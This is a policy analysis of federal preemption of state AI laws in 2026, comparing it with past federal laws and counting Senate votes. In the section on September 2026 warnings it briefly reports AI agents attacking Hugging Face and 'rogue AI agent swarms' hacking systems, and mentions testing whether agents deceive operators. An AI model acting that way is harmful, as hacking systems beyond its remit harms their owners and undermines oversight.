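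Blocking future state laws may matter more than overriding existing ones. Bullock worried less about losing SB 53 than about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and the risks harder to deny. If Congress blocks those laws, only Congress can respond to a new danger, and it rarely acts quickly. States can also correct their mistakes sooner, as Colorado did.

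State laws also offer protection if the federal government loses interest, because a state can keep enforcing its own law when a federal agency stops. The FRONTIER Act depends on the Commerce Department, and Bullock noted that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little concern about AI safety. Under the act, states could enforce the federal rules but not strengthen them.

The argument about federal expertise mostly supports passing a federal law, not removing state ones. Congress could license verifiers and give the Commerce Department emergency powers while leaving Illinois's audits alone. The specific reasons to preempt state laws are the cost of complying with overlapping rules, which so far is small for frontier developers, and the need for companies' support. The second reason is political, but it is serious if the alternative is no federal law at all.

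### Terms that might hold

Some opponents of preemption would accept it on conditions. ARI's blueprint for a federal framework includes "narrow state law preemption" if Congress meets certain terms. One possible condition is that state laws take effect again if the federal system fails, for example if the Commerce Department misses its deadlines or a court strikes down the audit rules.

Under the earlier scores, such a clause changes the supporters' decision, because a failed federal law would leave them with 4, the value of the state laws, instead of 0. At a 50 percent chance of failure, the deal is then worth 5.5 to them, and it beats having no federal law unless failure is certain. Companies would also do better than with no federal law, but they would lose the chance of facing only weak federal rules. A company that wants a strong national standard should be willing to give up that chance,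 so its reaction to the clause would be good evidence of what it wants.

The hard part is deciding who declares that the federal system has failed. If the commerce secretary does, supporters would be relying on the department they fear will neglect the law. If any state attorney general can, companies would have little certainty. A court applying fixed tests, such as whether the department has licensed any verifiers by a given date, would be harder for either side to manipulate. But a court can check whether a deadline was met much more easily than whether the audits are any good.

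## When has Congress acted after the states moved first?

Companies that normally oppose regulation sometimes ask Congress to regulate them. E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian explained why in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985). A company can usually tolerate one state's rule, but once several states have rules that conflict or keep getting stricter, it would rather have a single federal law that overrides them.

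The theory's main evidence came from air pollution law. Elliott and his coauthors argued that carmakers and the soft coal industry helped bring about the first significant federal laws because they feared state ones. They argued that the much stricter Clean Air Act of 1970 came about because President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival in the next election, each tried to look tougher on pollution than the other. Companies that seek federal law can therefore end up with more regulation than they asked for.

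*Timing and form of federal regulation*, a 2007 article by DeShazo and Jody Freeman, called the companies' motive "defensive preemption". According to the article, state laws also lead supporters of regulation to turn to Congress, because those laws don't satisfy them. A federal law becomes likely when companies and supporters of regulation want one at the same time.

### Cars

California ordered its health department to set limits on car exhaust in 1959, before any federal limit existed. Congress authorized national limits in 1965. It relied mainly on a federal health official's testimony that separate rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania would drive a carmaker mad, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). *Control of Automobile Emissions*, by Kennedy and Weekes, quotes a 1965 Senate report that found carmakers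 willing to accept national standards. California was still the only state with final standards of its own, so Congress was responding to a conflict it expected between state rules rather than an existing one.

The 1965 law didn't mention preemption. By 1967 several other states were preparing to follow California, and carmakers told Congress they needed a single national standard. Congress barred the states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California's members won an exception. An early version would have made California prove that national standards couldn't solve its smog problem. Kennedy and Weekes, lawyers for Los Angeles County, wrote that it took "a long and bitter battle" to shift the burden of proof to those who thought national standards were enough. The final text required the government to waive preemption for any state that had adopted standards before March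 30, 1966, which only California had done, unless it found specific grounds for refusing.

Congress thought carmakers could cope with one alternative to the federal emission standards. In 1977 it let other states adopt California's standards, as long as they copied them exactly and gave two years' notice. In 1990 it prohibited states from forcing carmakers to build a "third vehicle". Carmakers have therefore never had to design for more than two sets of emission rules.

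### Spam

Congress considered bills on unsolicited commercial email every year from 1998, but none passed both chambers until 2003, according to WilmerHale's *Congress Passes First National Spam Law; Critics Question Whether It Will Work*. By then more than 35 states had their own laws, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *New Federal Antispam Law* (2004). Appelman pointed out in an article on the new federal law that an email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so a marketer could hardly tell which state's law applied to a message.

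In the fall of 2003, California passed the strictest of these laws. From January 1, 2004, marketers would have needed a recipient's consent, or an existing business relationship, before sending advertising to any California email address. Marketers lobbied Congress aggressively to finish a federal law before that date, according to *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003). President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, and it took effect on January 1, when California's law would have.

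The federal law let marketers email anyone until the recipient told them to stop. It overrode state laws on commercial email, except for bans on false or deceptive messages. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* attributed the act's strong industry support to preemption.

California's deadline probably affected the timing and content of the federal spam law more than whether Congress acted. Spam was growing fast, voters hated it, and the Senate Commerce Committee had approved a bill in June, before California acted. The Senate passed it 97 to 0 in October. But similar bills had failed for five years, and marketers had never had such a strong reason to want a federal law.

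### Food labels and chemicals

Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically engineered food from July 1, 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Fewer than 1 in 500 Americans live in Vermont, but food companies distribute the same packages across several states, and they expected other states to pass similar laws. General Mills said it couldn't label products for just one state without sharply raising costs, and in March 2016 it announced it would use the labels nationwide.

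The food industry first asked Congress to preempt state laws while imposing hardly any federal requirements. In July 2015 the House passed a bill, 275 to 150, that would have overridden Vermont's law and left labeling voluntary. Supporters tried to add preemption to a spending bill that December, but congressional leaders left it out. In March 2016 a voluntary labeling bill got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

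Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, then negotiated a bill that required disclosure but let companies choose among words, a symbol and a digital code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Senate passed it 63 to 30 on July 7, six days after Vermont's law took effect, and President Obama signed it on July 29.

The chemicals reform enacted the same summer took longer to negotiate. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had left tens of thousands of chemicals on the market without a safety review. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the act required the agency to choose the least burdensome remedy. States including California, Maine and Washington restricted some chemicals themselves, and chemical makers came to want a federal program that customers would trust and that would limit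 further state bans.

Senators from both parties reached a first compromise in 2013, but negotiations over state authority took three more years. The House passed the final version 403 to 12, and Obama signed it in June 2016. It required the agency to review existing chemicals and removed the test that had defeated the asbestos ban. In exchange, federal decisions on a chemical would generally override new state restrictions on it. The case shows that industry pressure can also build gradually, without a single state deadline forcing Congress to act.

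### When Congress didn't act

In July 2003, California also became the first state to require companies to tell people when hackers had stolen their personal data. Two years later the data broker ChoicePoint warned Californians that criminals had obtained their records, and it warned people elsewhere after other states' attorneys general complained. Other states then passed similar laws, and Alabama became the 50th in 2018. Members of Congress introduced bills throughout those 15 years, but Congress passed notice rules for health data and no general law. In 2015, attorneys general from 47 states and territories urged Congress not to override state laws.

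Elliott and his coauthors would have expected a federal law on breach notices, since fifty states had fifty different rules. But a company can handle those differences fairly cheaply, because it knows where its customers live, can send each of them the letter their state requires, and has to do so only after a breach. Large companies would have liked a single rule, but few needed one by a particular date.

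Consumer privacy is harder to explain with this theory. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, with a deadline of January 1, 2020. In September 2019 the chief executives of 51 large companies asked Congress for a national law that would override the states' laws. Companies had a costly deadline in the largest state and agreed on what they wanted, but Congress passed nothing. The House privacy bill of 2022 failed over the same question of whether to override state laws.

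Companies also found that they could tolerate the state laws. Microsoft promised to extend the core California rights to all its American customers. Virginia passed a milder privacy law in 2021, and most of the roughly twenty states with broad privacy laws have stayed closer to Virginia's than to California's. As with data breaches, conflicts between state laws turned out to be less expensive than companies had warned.

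DeShazo's 2007 article predicted that Congress would soon pass a climate law, probably one that capped emissions and let companies trade permits, because state rules had brought industry and environmentalists to Congress together. Markey and Waxman proposed such a law in 2009, but their bill died in the Senate. Johnston (2014) argued in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that most states would have lost from the law because they rely on coal or gas for electricity. Johnston's theory is that heavily developed states support federal standards to impose the costs they already bear on their competitors. Carmakers no longer needed Congress to set a single national standard for greenhouse gases, because they got one through a 2009 agreement with California and the Obama administration.

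### What separates the successes from the failures

| Subject | State deadline | Could companies treat each state differently? | Companies' position | General federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | California's standards, with other states preparing theirs | Only at great expense | United | 1965 and 1967 |
| Spam | California, January 2004 | No, because addresses don't show the state | Marketers united | 2003 |
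| Engineered food | Vermont, July 2016 | Only at great expense | Mostly united | 2016 |
| Chemicals | None that stood out | Only at great expense for many products | Mostly united | 2016 |
| Data breaches | California, July 2003 | Yes, with different letters | Mild support for one rule | None |
| Consumer privacy | California, January 2020 | Mostly | United on preemption, less so on details | None |
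| Climate change | California and several northeastern states | Mostly, because power plants don't move | Divided | None |

The best predictor of whether Congress acts is whether a company can treat each state differently at a reasonable cost. If it can't, it has to either follow the strictest state's rule everywhere or leave that state. Larger states are usually harder to leave, but Vermont's law still mattered because leaving would have meant reorganizing regional distribution.

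A costly deadline seems to help, but chemical makers got a federal law without one, and Congress didn't pass a privacy law despite California's deadline. A deadline can make a bill urgent when Congress already has a text that both parties can accept, as it did with spam. Agreement among companies also wasn't enough to pass the privacy bills, whose supporters still had to satisfy members who wanted to keep their own states' rules.

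All of the federal laws in the table passed with broad support as separate measures, not as parts of must-pass bills. The food industry's attempt to use the 2015 spending bill failed, as did Republican leaders' attempt to put AI preemption in the 2025 defense bill. Supporters may be most tempted to add preemption to a must-pass bill when it doesn't have enough support to pass by itself, but that lack of support also makes the attempt likely to fail.

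The four laws also gave people who wanted regulation something in return. The Senate rejected voluntary food labels and accepted mandatory ones within four months. Congress has occasionally blocked state rules without replacing them, as it did in 1998 with a moratorium on new state taxes on internet access. But that moratorium only cost states revenue, while the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have removed protections that voters knew about, including those for children.

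Seven cases can't establish a general rule, especially because people tend to remember the disputes that ended in a famous law. They still help in judging which existing AI laws are likely to lead companies to turn to Congress.

### Does AI fit?

Training a frontier model costs too much to repeat for each state. If California banned the release of models with certain abilities, a developer would have to change its model everywhere or withdraw it from California. Carmakers were in a similar position in 1967. But California and New York dropped such bans from their bills, and a developer can send each state a separate report, as companies do after a data breach. The governors who insisted on milder bills may therefore have reduced the pressure on Congress as well as on companies.

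The Illinois audits, which start in January 2028, are the closest parallel to Vermont's deadline. If companies respond as Elliott and his coauthors predicted, they should lobby hardest for a federal law during 2027. But a yearly audit is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and one auditor's report might satisfy several states. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, which suggests it finds the law tolerable. Companies would be under much more pressure to seek a federal law if several states required different audits, or if one let its regulators stop a release.

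Chatbot rules are a closer match to the spam law than the frontier laws are. A company can usually tell which state a user is in and check ages only where the law requires it, but it can't easily retrain a model to speak differently to teenagers in Oregon and Texas. State chatbot laws also conflict more than the frontier laws do, and California's new child safety audits add a cost in the largest state. Congress already has several competing bills on children and chatbots to work with.

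In 1967 a few carmakers all asked Congress for the same thing, but the AI industry is divided. Large AI companies disagree about how strict a national standard should be, as spending by rival super PACs showed. Smaller firms and businesses that only use AI worry about different state laws than frontier developers do.

AI companies can also try to get a state law changed instead of turning to Congress. Colorado replaced its algorithmic discrimination law before the original took effect, so businesses there never had to decide how much they wanted a federal one. Johnston's explanation for the failure of climate legislation applies less to AI, because only a few states are home to frontier developers. Members from most other states could vote for audits without hurting a local industry.

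### What happened to the stricter state rules

In two of the four cases, federal action weakened protection in the states that had gone furthest. Californians lost a rule that barred senders from emailing them advertising without their consent. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney also expected the federal spam act to override the private lawsuits that many state laws allowed, which would leave Californians with few chances to sue. People in states without a spam law gained their first protection, though they had to opt out of each sender's messages.

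The federal labeling law overrode Vermont's as soon as Obama signed it, but companies didn't have to comply with the federal rules until January 2022. For more than five years, no American government required labels on genetically engineered food. The federal law also gave the Agriculture Department no power to fine violators. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would create the same risk of a gap for state audit rules.

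The chemicals law left the states more power. It mainly limited future state action, preserving restrictions imposed before April 22, 2016, and older programs such as California's warning labels for chemicals that cause cancer. It also gave people in every state a stronger federal agency, which in 2024 banned the only kind of asbestos that companies were still importing.

For almost six decades, California's exception looked like the best of these bargains. Federal standards spread pollution controls to every state, and California could keep tightening its own. The government granted the state more than 100 waivers and similar approvals, denied one request and withdrew one waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). By 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. Together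 with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new car registrations.

In 2025 Congress canceled three of the waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. *Up in the Air* (Pilchen, Bunger and colleagues, 2025) called this the most significant threat ever to California's authority. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress* (Shepardson, 2026). Carmakers had accepted one exception to national standards in 1967, but by 2025 that exception covered a large part of the market and would have required them to sell a different kind of car.

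Congress repealed California vehicle waivers in 2025 using the Congressional Review Act, which lets it repeal recent agency regulations without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025) described this as a new use of the act. California sued, arguing that a waiver isn't a regulation. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency decided that Congress should have had the chance to review four more waivers, including one from 2009. Shepardson reported that Judge Beryl Howell blocked that effort on September 2 and that the lawsuit over the 2025 repeal was still pending.

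An AI law could copy the 1967 bargain by letting Illinois keep its audits and letting other states adopt them word for word, so that no developer would face more than two systems. The exception would be harder to undo if Congress wrote it into the statute, because opponents would normally need 60 senators to remove it. If Illinois instead needed a waiver from the commerce secretary, a later administration could refuse it, and a later Congress might try to cancel it by a simple majority.

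## Did the warnings and elections of autumn 2026 make a federal law likelier?

Pressure from state laws usually builds over years, but a single disaster can move Congress within weeks. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. Thomas Birkland defined the term in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, as an event that is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or shows that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials have little chance to play it down.

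Birkland found that these events matter most when organized advocates are ready to use them. Scientists and engineers used each big earthquake to argue for federal research. Hurricanes had fewer such advocates and changed the debate in Congress less.

The Exxon Valdez oil spill is the closest parallel to the dispute over AI. Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills, and the two chambers couldn't agree whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. In March 1989 the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later without a dissenting vote, and the act left states free to impose tougher liability.

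Other disasters have not led to a new federal law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a plan to extend background checks for gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of what it needed. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Congress passed a gun law in about a month. That law was narrower than the background check plan, and the Senate's Republican leader supported it.

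### The warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He said he was leaving partly because people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly voiced fears about their companies' products. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI stocks fell around the world on September 14.

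By autumn 2026, lawmakers could point to real incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as well as predictions. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites and systems, Solender reported. They asked for a vote on their year-old bill to evaluate powerful models and argued that the industry's own tests weren't enough.

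Other members of both parties proposed measures or revived old ones:

- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted a House bill that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" that a person can activate.
- John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a Senate bill for a kill switch under the control of companies, not the government. He planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 16, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
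- Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus on small AI businesses that also planned to start work on a federal framework.
- In October senators from both parties proposed that the Defense Department write reporting requirements for its large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

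So the warnings did bring attention, which is the effect Birkland measured. They made a weaker focusing event than the oil spill, though.

| Birkland's condition | Exxon Valdez, 1989 | AI warnings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and rare | Yes | Partly, since AI researchers had issued warnings for years |
| Harm, or a sign of worse harm | Oil along Alaska's coast | Hacked systems, plus predictions that many politicians doubt |
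| A particular place or group suffers | Fishing towns on Prince William Sound | No group of victims that most voters could name |
| Public and officials learn together | Yes | Yes |

The third condition may matter most. Elliston Berry and her mother could describe to senators what a deepfake had done to them, while Coxon could describe only what he feared, which is easier for a politician to dismiss. Polls also suggest the public reacted mildly, since about the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in late September as in February.

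### The Cruz-Klobuchar draft

Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were already negotiating a Senate bill when the warnings came. Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess but canceled it to concentrate on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The warnings made the talks more urgent, and on September 10 Gold reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

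The senators hadn't published the bill, so reporters learned its terms from aides and lobbyists. It would give companies with the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The bill's section on court review would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

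If government auditors found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the government could block its release, and the developer could ask a federal judge to lift the order. Illinois might no longer be able to require an audit of how the developer handles biological risks.

A duty of care spares Congress from predicting which tests will suit next year's models. But companies can't be sure what "reasonable" means until regulators or judges decide, and the House and Senate had already spent months disagreeing over a duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act. Being able to block a model would be more useful than a lawsuit in the case of the virus, because no court could undo an epidemic. It would also give a great deal of power to whichever official decides that a model is unsafe, and the senators were still debating how far that power should go.

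### Why the talks stalled

On September 13, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation." He also signaled that the House wouldn't act before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. The next day, President Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and said the government already had adequate tools to regulate technology companies. Rozen took this to suggest that Trump wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

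Senate Republicans therefore had little reason to make difficult concessions. Thune still said Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without harming America's position in the AI race. But even if senators had agreed on a bill, the House wasn't going to consider it and the president might have vetoed it.

The senators also disagreed among themselves, mainly about four things:

- **Who tests the models.** Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
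- **What happens to state laws.** Cruz said that a federal standard had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws.
- **Which risks to cover.** Cruz described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats. Cantwell, the top Democrat on his committee, also wanted rules on loss of human control, children's use of AI and automated decisions about people's lives.
- **Who negotiates.** Cantwell wasn't part of the talks in October, although the bill would go through the committee on which she leads the Democrats.

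Cantwell raised concerns publicly on September 9, and Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) predicted a "rocky road" for the bill. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

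On October 7 Cantwell released her own six-point framework, without legislative text. Under it, NIST, the federal standards agency, would set binding standards for frontier models. Government testers and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies met the standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that government experts might check whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, while outside groups might check whether an AI agent deceives its operators.

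The dispute over testing looks easier to settle than the others. Cantwell's framework already uses both kinds of tester, and the FRONTIER Act would combine private verifiers with a federal license. The dispute over state laws is harder, because Cruz wants to override some of them and many Democrats see that as a reason to vote no. Cantwell also opposed the House's 2022 privacy bill, which she considered too weak.

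### Counting votes for 2027

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the wins to voters' frustration with Trump. The next morning, Democrats had flipped seven Republican Senate seats to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would finish with about 255 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). By mid-November, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) put the Senate gain at eight seats, which would make 55, and Hickenlooper wrote on November 19 that the total could reach 56.

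The table shows how many Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus if all 100 senators vote.

| Democratic seats | Republicans needed for cloture (60 votes) | Republicans needed to override a veto (67 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 47 (Congress ending in January 2027) | 13 of 53 | 20 of 53 |
| 54 | 6 of 46 | 13 of 46 |
| 55 | 5 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| 56 | 4 of 44 | 11 of 44 |

In the House, 255 Democrats could pass a bill without any Republican votes, with 37 votes to spare. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes if every member votes, so 35 of about 180 Republicans would have to join them. In November 2026, when Democrats held 214 seats, an override would have needed 76 Republicans.

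The Senate could reach the 60 votes needed for cloture if Democrats hold 55 seats and five Republicans join them. Thune, Cruz, Hawley, Kennedy and Todd Young of Indiana have each sponsored or negotiated a bill on AI safety or testing, and none faced voters in 2026. But they don't agree on a bill. Young's, which Cantwell cosponsored, would write NIST's AI center into law and have it develop voluntary standards, while Kennedy's deals only with the kill switch. A bill that overrides enough state laws to satisfy Cruz would probably lose some Democrats.

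Democrats may not stay united on other parts of the bill either. Mesa recalled that the party held the White House and both chambers in 2021, yet infighting among its own members sank President Biden's main spending plan. Its new members range from democratic socialists to moderates who won in states that Trump carried. If four Democratic senators opposed the bill because they thought the audit rules too strict or too weak, a 55-seat majority would need nine Republican votes instead of five.

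A veto is a larger obstacle than the filibuster. Democrats could abolish the filibuster and pass an AI bill with 51 votes, but Trump could still veto it. He vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode only one veto. Republicans who privately favor a safety law may prefer to change its terms until Trump accepts them, as he accepted the Take It Down Act.

A bill passed in the lame-duck session could also run out of time. If it reaches Trump after December 22, his ten days to act would run past the end of the current Congress on January 3. He could then kill it by not signing it, and the new Congress couldn't override him.

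### What Democrats plan to do

The Democrats' clearest gain was control of the schedule. A Democratic Speaker can bring up an AI bill that Johnson would have ignored, and Cantwell is in line to chair Senate Commerce. Cantwell's aide said the October framework could become more than one bill and that the senator intended to find Republican partners.

In his November letter to the candidates for majority leader, Hickenlooper asked for a "day-one plan" on AI that would support outside evaluation of models, reduce the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and set clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors without human direction. He proposed a select committee as well, but that would affect the vote count less than a willing Commerce chair would.

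Hickenlooper told Fortune that the election was "not a mandate" but a to-do list. That is a sensible reading, because most voters cared more about prices than about AI. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) also noted that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Democrats have promised to act on affordability too, and a new majority has limited time on the Senate floor.

After the election, the Senate moved quickly on a permitting bill that would make data centers pay for the power lines and substations built to serve them, voting 73 to 25 in early November to begin debate. The bill would protect households from higher electricity costs and speed up approval of energy projects, which companies want. Trump endorsed it and both parties could claim credit for it, but it does not address what AI models can do.

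### Using the defense bill

The annual defense bill could get an AI measure past several of these obstacles, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Three bills on computer chips show how this works, though they would limit China's access to AI rather than protect Americans from harmful AI products.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of foreign machines that make advanced chips.

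Banks got his bill into the Senate's version of the defense bill by July 15, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). An effort to include all three measures was under way that week, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The September warnings came later, so they can't explain why Congress was already considering the measures.

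The measures still needed approval from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Scott first signaled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker who needed to approve them. A proposal in a must-pass bill thus avoids a separate floor vote but still needs the support of the chair of the committee with jurisdiction.

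Congress dropped a similar chip measure from the 2025 defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's backing. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million fighting the measure and now claimed to support it. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Even so, the new defense bill hadn't passed by early December, and leaders could still change it.

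Rules for frontier developers would be harder to add to the defense bill. The chip bills concern a military rival and don't replace any state laws, and the relevant leaders had agreed on them by December. The audit bill has no settled text and no agreement on state laws, and Republican leaders failed to put preemption in the 2025 defense bill. Smaller AI measures are a better fit. The October proposal on defense contractors would apply to companies through their dealings with the Pentagon, though a developer might avoid it by not selling to the military. Some senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption might make it safer for competitors to agree to slow down together, since such agreements can lead to antitrust lawsuits.

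The defense bill also has an advantage if the president is hostile, because members who wouldn't defy Trump over AI alone might do so over military pay and weapons. Congress overrode only one of his first-term vetoes, that of a defense bill he rejected partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. The House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13. The next chance to use the defense bill would come in 2027, and Congress often doesn't finish it until December.

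### Acting without Congress

The president can get some of what a law would provide without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 that month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

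Early access lets government experts look for dangerous abilities before the public can use a model, which is much of what Cantwell and Klobuchar want from testing. It also happened much faster than a law could have. But outsiders can't judge how well it works. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

An executive order is also easy to reverse. Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report on their largest models lasted until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The voluntary measures that AI executives accepted in September 2026 are weaker still, because a company can skip an outside assessment without breaking the law.

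Executive action could make a law less likely by letting members of Congress say that someone is already dealing with the problem. Trump made much the same argument when he said that existing powers were enough. Executive action could also make a law more likely if companies accept audits in exchange for the FRONTIER Act's protection from sudden orders. If companies push for that trade in 2027, they would give Republican senators a reason to support a bill that the president doesn't need.

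### Who expects a law?

Few people involved expected a federal law in 2026. Kennedy said in September that passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and likely in the lame-duck session too. Rozen wrote that the Cruz-Klobuchar bill faced long odds even if Congress approved it. Klobuchar was still working toward an agreement, and Cruz said he wanted to move forward but was frustrated by the lack of one.

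Forecasts for the new Congress are more hopeful, though cautious. Smith wrote that the midterms wouldn't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, which Smith attributed to the new political landscape. But investors may have been worried about limits on data centers or something else, so the fall is weak evidence that they expect safety rules.

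A federal law on frontier models before January 3, 2027, looks very unlikely. The chances for 2027 and 2028 are better than they were in August 2026, mainly because House leaders will no longer be blocking a bill and cloture in the Senate will require four to six Republican votes instead of thirteen. The September warnings probably contributed less than the election did. They may not have had their full effect yet, since Congress took 17 months to respond to the Exxon Valdez spill, and the same delay would put an AI law in early 2028. A much worse incident, with victims, could shorten the delay.

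Several developments would be good evidence that a law is close:

- Cruz and Klobuchar publish a text, and Cantwell sponsors it. Until then, the committee's leaders in both parties aren't behind the same bill.
- The bill gets a markup and at least six Republican senators say they will vote for cloture on it.
- Trump or his advisers name conditions for signing an AI safety bill, instead of saying that current powers are enough.
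- A large developer and a group that has opposed preemption, such as ARI, both accept the same clause on state laws.
- The House and Senate put identical AI language in their versions of the 2027 defense bill, with the consent of the Commerce and Energy and Commerce chairs.

New caucuses, letters, hearings and bill introductions are much weaker signs. There were plenty of them in September 2026, yet the Senate talks had stalled before the month ended.
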